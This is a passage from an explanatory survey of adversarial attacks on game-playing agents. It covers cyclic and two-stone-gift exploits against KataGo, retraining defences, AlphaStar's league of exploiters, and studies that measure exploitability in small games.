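The adversary is a poor Go player. Tony Wang, a novice on the team, beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points. The researchers also let the public play it online, and after more than 2,300 games it had a beginner's rating, around 17 kyu. In these games the adversary's search predicted KataGo's moves instead of its human opponent's, but Wang and colleagues doubt that better predictions would have helped much. These losses complete a cycle, since the adversary beats KataGo and KataGo beats novices. The cycle counts against the spinning-top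 argument, unless KataGo is further from the tip than its rating suggests.

### How much search helps

A search with no limit would never make a mistake, and KataGo made fewer mistakes when given more visits. Wang and colleagues took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits and found the last position in each from which it could still have won. With 50,000 visits it chose a winning move in five of these positions, and with 500,000 in eight.

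These games came from an early version of the adversary, which had trained against KataGo using no more than 256 visits. The final version sets traps that take more moves to complete. In a sample of its wins against KataGo with 10 million visits, the capture came 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to save the game, compared with 6.4 moves in games against less search. In five positions taken from games that KataGo had lost with 1 million visits, it still chose a losing move when given a billion. More search makes KataGo harder to exploit, but it is not a practical fix, because even 10 million visits take more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware.

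### Other programs and human players

Wang and colleagues tested the adversary, without further training, against two other superhuman Go programs. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo, which suggests that the weakness is not specific to one network's weights. These win rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat either program, and the adversary's search was still predicting KataGo's moves instead of its opponent's.

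Humans transferred the attack much more successfully. Pelrine studied the adversary's games and then played without computer help. *Human games*, also on the project's website, lists 14 wins in 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo that was then the strongest program on the KGS online server. In the one loss, Pelrine captured the ring but the program had enough points elsewhere to win. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero with 100,000 visits each, and won 6 of 9 games against Leela Zero with 4,096 visits. Other players have since used the attack against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

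Pelrine even won after giving JBXKata005 nine handicap stones, which are free moves at the start of the game. A professional with that advantage would beat practically any opponent. By contrast, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, received a two-stone handicap when he beat KataGo two games to one in July 2026, according to 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026). The matches used different versions of KataGo under different conditions, so the comparison is rough.

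Pelrine's wins show that the exploit is a general strategy, not a memorised sequence of moves. They also show that an attacker doesn't need access to the target program if someone has already found the weakness in a similar one.

### How many weaknesses remain

A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but not how many others there are. Training rewards an adversary for winning, so once one exploit wins reliably, there is little incentive to find another. In Go, the adversary that won by passing never discovered the exploit that uses a ring of stones, which researchers found only after they had blocked the easier passing exploit.

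About 220 million steps into its training, the cyclic adversary was exploiting another weakness in KataGo. When KataGo played without search, the adversary beat it by capturing large groups that had almost no adjacent empty points left. Most of these groups were not rings. This method almost never worked when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits, and the adversary later switched to capturing rings.

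The patch against passing also created a new weakness, because Go has standoffs in which whoever moves first loses stones, and a program that may not pass has to move. Another adversary learned to set up these standoffs and consistently beat the patched KataGo, but it lost to the unpatched one. *Adversarial policies in Go*, on the same website, describes a later attack on a December 2023 version of KataGo that does not involve rings. KataGo gave away two stones for no valid reason, and the adversary won 91% of games against it at 512 visits.

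## Whether retraining or a population of opponents makes agents harder to exploit

An obvious remedy for an exploitable agent is to train it further against the adversary that beats it. Gleave and colleagues tried this with the runner in You Shall Not Pass, which had lost to a blocker lying on the ground. They trained one copy of the runner against only this adversary, and another against a random mix of the adversary and the normal blocker. The adversary's win rate fell from 87% to around 10% against both copies, but the first copy lost its ability to play against the normal blocker. The second kept more of that ability, though the normal blocker won 57% of games against it, compared with 48% against the original runner.

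Gleave and colleagues then froze the retrained runners and trained new adversaries against them. The new adversaries won at least as often as the first one had. Like the first, they lay on the ground, but they won by tripping the runner, whereas the first had won without touching it. They also beat the original runner, so retraining had not created this weakness.

### Retraining in Go

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded to the cyclic attack in a similar way. In December 2022, he began starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from hand-written positions based on the attack. The share grew to a few tenths of a percent as online players found other versions of the attack. The resulting networks defended well against the original adversary.

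Tseng and colleagues trained new adversaries against these networks and against two programs of their own. They made one by putting KataGo through nine rounds of attack and defence, and the other by replacing KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer. Their results cover KataGo networks up to May 2024:

| Victim | Attack | Victim's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's training compute, relative to victim's |
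|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Two-stone gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, new adversary | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, final-round adversary | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
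| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, final-round adversary | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

In the gift attack, KataGo gives up two stones where it needs to capture one back. The adversary has arranged the board so that this recapture would repeat an earlier position, which the rules forbid, and one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo's network receives a list of the moves this rule forbids, and the gift would gain nothing even if the recapture were legal.

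Wu added positions from the gift attack and the newer cyclic attack to KataGo's training in February 2024. Tseng and colleagues still found another cyclic attack, with a larger, more oblong ring, that beat the May 2024 network. The extra training for this attack took 293 GPU-days (days of computation on one graphics processor), less than 1% of the 41,511 used to train the KataGo network. The compute column also includes the compute used to train the older adversary from which each new one started.

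### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu's method requires someone to collect the positions. Tseng and colleagues automated the process by training the victim and the adversary in turn. In each round, the victim played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself. Once the victim's win rate levelled off, they trained the adversary against the improved victim.

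With 256 visits of search, each victim soon won more than 95% of games against the adversary it had trained on. It also generally beat the adversaries from earlier rounds. But the final victim still lost to the final adversary and to adversaries trained separately. One of these separately trained adversaries started from an early version that did not yet use the cyclic attack. It developed its own cyclic attack without ever playing the victims from the intermediate rounds.

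The victims apparently learned to handle particular rings without learning to recognise the threat in general. The successful attacks differed in the ring's size, its position and the group of stones inside it, but the defence is always to capture the inner group before the adversary captures the ring. Tseng and colleagues estimate that an amateur could do this almost every time.

Hardening also made KataGo worse at ordinary Go. The original KataGo won 66% of games against the hardened version when both used 4,096 visits. This win rate means the hardened version's exploitability is at least 0.32 at that level of search, while the final adversary's 59% win rate gives a lower bound of only 0.18.

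### What the vision transformer test rules out

KataGo and the other Go programs known to lose to the cyclic attack use, or probably use, convolutional networks. These networks combine information from small neighbouring patches of the board, which Wu thought might explain why KataGo misjudges the safety of large groups. A vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly. Tseng and colleagues trained one from scratch through self-play, so it could not have copied the weakness from a convolutional program. They estimate that it reaches top human level with 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals.

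The transformer lost 78% of games to an adapted cyclic adversary with twice that much search. The original adversary, with no further training, won 2.5% of games when the transformer used 512 visits. Convolution is therefore not necessary for the weakness. The remaining possible causes are self-play training of this kind and deep learning more generally, though a much deeper transformer might still avoid the problem.

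The figure of 467% for the attack's compute relative to the victim's is misleading because the victim had only 563 GPU-days of training and the adversary's total includes 2,223 GPU-days used for the original cyclic adversary. Adapting that adversary took about 409 GPU-days.

### Attacks became more expensive

The defences made some attacks harder. The original adversary, after 2,223 GPU-days, won 97% of games against undefended KataGo with 4,096 visits. The final-round adversary took 7,337 GPU-days in total and won 59% against the hardened version, also with 4,096 visits. The new adversary that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096, and further training did not help.

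The hardened version of KataGo was no harder to attack when it used little search. After 500 GPU-days of training, the new adversary won more than 60% of games against it at 256 visits. The original adversary had taken longer to learn to beat undefended KataGo.

Defending against any one fixed adversary took little compute. Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much compute as training the victims. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program, but that would require ways to find varied attacks with less compute, or victims that generalise better from the attacks they have seen.

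### AlphaStar's league

DeepMind's AlphaStar, a 2019 program for the video game StarCraft II, played throughout its training against opponents meant to expose its weaknesses. In StarCraft II, players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, and they can see enemy units only near their own. Each player commands one of three races, which have different units and buildings.

In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe a league of twelve learning agents, with one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters for each race. All of them start from networks that imitate human players. During training, the system regularly adds frozen copies of the agents to the league as opponents. Over 44 days, the league created almost 900 players.

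| Agent | Opponents | When the league saves a copy | Reset after saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 35% current main agents, 50% all frozen players, 15% past main exploiters and old main agents it can no longer beat | At regular intervals | Never |
| Main exploiter | Current main agents; if it wins less than 20% of the time, half its games are against their older copies | When it beats all three main agents in over 70% of games, or at a time limit | Always |
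| League exploiter | All frozen players | When it beats every player in the league in over 70% of games, or at a time limit | 25% of the time |

An exploiter has to find a strategy that beats the current opponents, but it doesn't have to be a good player overall. The main agents then train against a saved copy of it. Resetting the exploiter to the network that imitates humans makes it more likely to find a different weakness next time.

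Fictitious play would draw opponents evenly from the past, so a single new exploiter among 900 players would appear in only one game in 900. The league instead favours opponents that the agent tends to lose to. If x is the agent's chance of beating an opponent, that opponent gets the weight

$$f(x) = (1-x)^p$$

and its share of games is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. The number p sets how strongly the league favours difficult opponents. With p = 2 and winning chances of 90%, 50% and 10%, the weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.81. The three opponents then get about 1%, 23% and 76% of the games. This pushes the agent to improve its worst results rather than its average.

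Main exploiters that keep losing badly learn little, so the league gives them easier games by using the weight x(1 − x), which favours evenly matched opponents. The same three opponents would get about 21%, 58% and 21% of the games.

### Whether the exploiters made AlphaStar robust

Vinyals and colleagues tested parts of the league in a smaller setup with one map, one race and less training. The main agent's rating was 1,540 when the league contained only main agents, 1,693 with main exploiters added, and 1,824 with league exploiters added as well. Exploiters therefore improved play against the fixed, varied set of test opponents used for the ratings. None of these opponents had trained to beat the agent being tested, so the ratings do not measure exploitability.

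In the same setup, agents trained by plain self-play achieved a high rating but were more likely to forget how to beat their own past versions. The full league contained around three million rock-paper-scissors cycles that included at least one exploiter, but only about 200 among main agents alone, so the main agents improved fairly steadily.

AlphaStar was rated above 99.8% of ranked human players in online games. It played under anonymous accounts, so opponents could not study it over many games. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that this evaluation does not directly measure how exploitable AlphaStar is under repeated play.

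Huang, Wu and colleagues, in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, found signs of weakness in the released recordings of those games. Players in Grandmaster, the top human league, easily beat AlphaStar with uncommon strategies such as the cannon rush, an early attack with defensive towers built near the opponent's base. Vinyals and colleagues had included a cannon rush among the 17 strategies they used to check robustness, so passing a test against one version of a strategy evidently did not guarantee that AlphaStar could withstand human versions of it. Huang and colleagues suggest that AlphaStar was vulnerable because it rarely scouted to see what its opponent was building.

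AlphaStar's main exploiters won less often as training went on, which Vinyals and colleagues took as a sign that the main agents were becoming more robust. Huang and colleagues saw a similar decline when they rebuilt AlphaStar's league, but concluded that the exploiters were losing their ability to find weaknesses. Both explanations could be partly true, and the exploiters' win rates alone are not enough to tell them apart.

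Huang and colleagues therefore gave some exploiters specific build orders to follow, choosing ones that the main agent played well or had barely explored. They also trained agents to predict the opponent's strategy and rewarded useful scouting. After ten days of training, their main agent won at least 44% of its games against every player in their league and in the rebuilt AlphaStar league. The rebuilt AlphaStar won 1% of its games against its toughest opponent. Both agents had the same computing resources, far less than the original AlphaStar had.

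After 50 days, the agent played 20 games against each of three professionals, who were encouraged to look for weaknesses. It won 10, 12 and 10 games. Its win rate was highest at the start and fell as the professionals learned how it played. None of them found a strategy that beat it consistently, though 20 games gave them less opportunity to search for one than training an adversary would.

### Attacking agents trained against populations

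Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, tested a simpler kind of population by training new adversaries against the finished agents. They alternated between training one agent against n opponents and training each opponent against that agent. The opponents differed only in their random starting weights. Every policy trained for 25 million steps, so the whole process took n + 1 times as many steps as the main agent's own training.

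The first game was Laser Tag, in which two players move around a grid and score by tagging each other with a beam. Adversaries needed fewer than 15 million steps on average to outperform agents trained by self-play, and almost twice as many to outperform agents trained with 80 opponents. But using 80 opponents multiplied the defender's total training by 81.

The population-trained agents lost their advantage when the adversaries kept training. By 50 million steps, the adversaries were beating them on average, while the adversaries' average results against the self-play agents had worsened. Czempin and Gleave suspect that training against the self-play agents was unstable. An adversary could use its best version instead of its last, so this decline is weak evidence that the self-play agents were harder to exploit.

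In Simple Push, one player knows which of two landmarks is the real target and the other has to work it out. Adversaries could not beat the self-play agents until Czempin and Gleave added a message channel that had no effect on the game itself but let an adversary confuse its opponent. Training against two opponents largely stopped this attack. Using 4, 8 or 16 brought no clear further benefit, whereas larger populations did delay attacks in Laser Tag.

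Delaying attackers can be useful if they have limited computing power or if the developer limits how many games they can play, but it does not by itself make the agent less exploitable.

### Exact measurements in smaller games

Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, compared seven training methods in five games where they could calculate exploitability exactly. The games were a version of Liar's Dice and two versions each of tic-tac-toe and 3-by-3 Hex, both played without seeing the opponent's moves. They tried 50 settings for each method in each game, with three runs per setting. They then ran the five best settings for each method and game ten more times, for 7,000 runs in total.

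Lanctot and colleagues introduced one of the methods, policy-space response oracles, in 2017. It repeatedly finds an equilibrium mixture of the policies trained so far, then trains a new policy to beat that mixture. It approximates double oracle, an older algorithm that uses exact best responses and is guaranteed to approach equilibrium.

This method and others based on fictitious play or regret minimisation did no better than generic policy gradient methods, which train by self-play and make actions more likely when they lead to better results. The regret-based method did poorly in every game. Policy-space response oracles found an equilibrium in some runs of one Hex game, but did poorly in most of the others. The method based on fictitious play matched or came close to the policy gradient methods in a few cases.

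The successful policy gradient methods were not the naive self-play that cycles in rock-paper-scissors. Rudolph and colleagues tuned them carefully and rewarded them for keeping their choices random. One of them, magnetic mirror descent, chooses its next policy by maximising

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,q(a) \;-\; \alpha\, D(\pi,\rho) \;-\; D(\pi,\pi_t)/\eta$$

Here π(a) is the new policy's probability of choosing action a, and q(a) is the value of that action. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two policies differ. The second term pulls the policy toward a reference policy ρ, such as one that chooses every action equally often. The last term keeps it close to the current policy πₜ. The constants α and η set the strength of these two effects.

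Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player faces its own current policy of 40% rock, 30% paper and 30% scissors. An ordinary best response always plays paper, which has an exploitability of 1. With α = 1, ρ an even mix and the last term omitted, the new policy is about 33% rock, 37% paper and 30% scissors. Its exploitability is about 0.035, compared with 0.1 for the original policy, and repeating the step brings it closer to an even mix. In games where the equilibrium is not an even mix, a constant pull toward an even mix leaves some error.

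Rudolph and colleagues caution that their results may not hold for other games, settings or longer training. They tested only one version of each game-theoretic approach and stopped every run after 10 million steps, although early tests suggested that all the methods would keep improving. They had predicted that the game-theoretic methods would do worse, so they published the tuning results in full.

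### How far the results conflict

Rudolph and colleagues' findings are evidence against the idea that self-play needs a population of opponents to reach low exploitability. They conflict less with Czempin and Gleave's results, because the two studies tested different things. Rudolph and colleagues gave every method the same number of training steps, while Czempin and Gleave gave the population up to 81 times as many steps as the main agent alone, then measured how long an attack took. Populations could be a poor use of a fixed number of training steps and still help a developer with computing power to spare.

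The games also differ in whether a player needs to randomise. When moves are hidden, a player often has to randomise to avoid being predictable, and the methods that did well in Rudolph and colleagues' tests encourage this. Go has no hidden information, so a perfect player doesn't need to randomise. KataGo loses to the cyclic attack because it misjudges the position, and more random moves would not obviously correct that.

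In StarCraft, strategies are also hard to discover. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units will usually do worse when it first tries flying units, because it does not yet know how to use them. It may never make the long series of correct moves that would show their value. Human examples and specialised exploiters could help with this, even if they help little in a small card or board game.

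Lanier, Monette and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games*, note that earlier benchmarks, including those of Rudolph and colleagues, contain little of this difficulty. They built harder versions of small games, in which players must cross a grid to carry out each choice but exploitability is still easy to calculate. Starting some training games from recorded mid-game positions let regularised self-play reach lower exploitability with the same amount of computation. Wu similarly used hand-written positions in KataGo. In games with hidden information, however, this method can also shift the equilibrium, because the starting positions change what players should believe about their opponents' hidden cards. Lanier and colleagues reduced this bias by telling the agent which kind of start each game had. They still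 consider finding approximate equilibria computationally infeasible for games as large as StarCraft.
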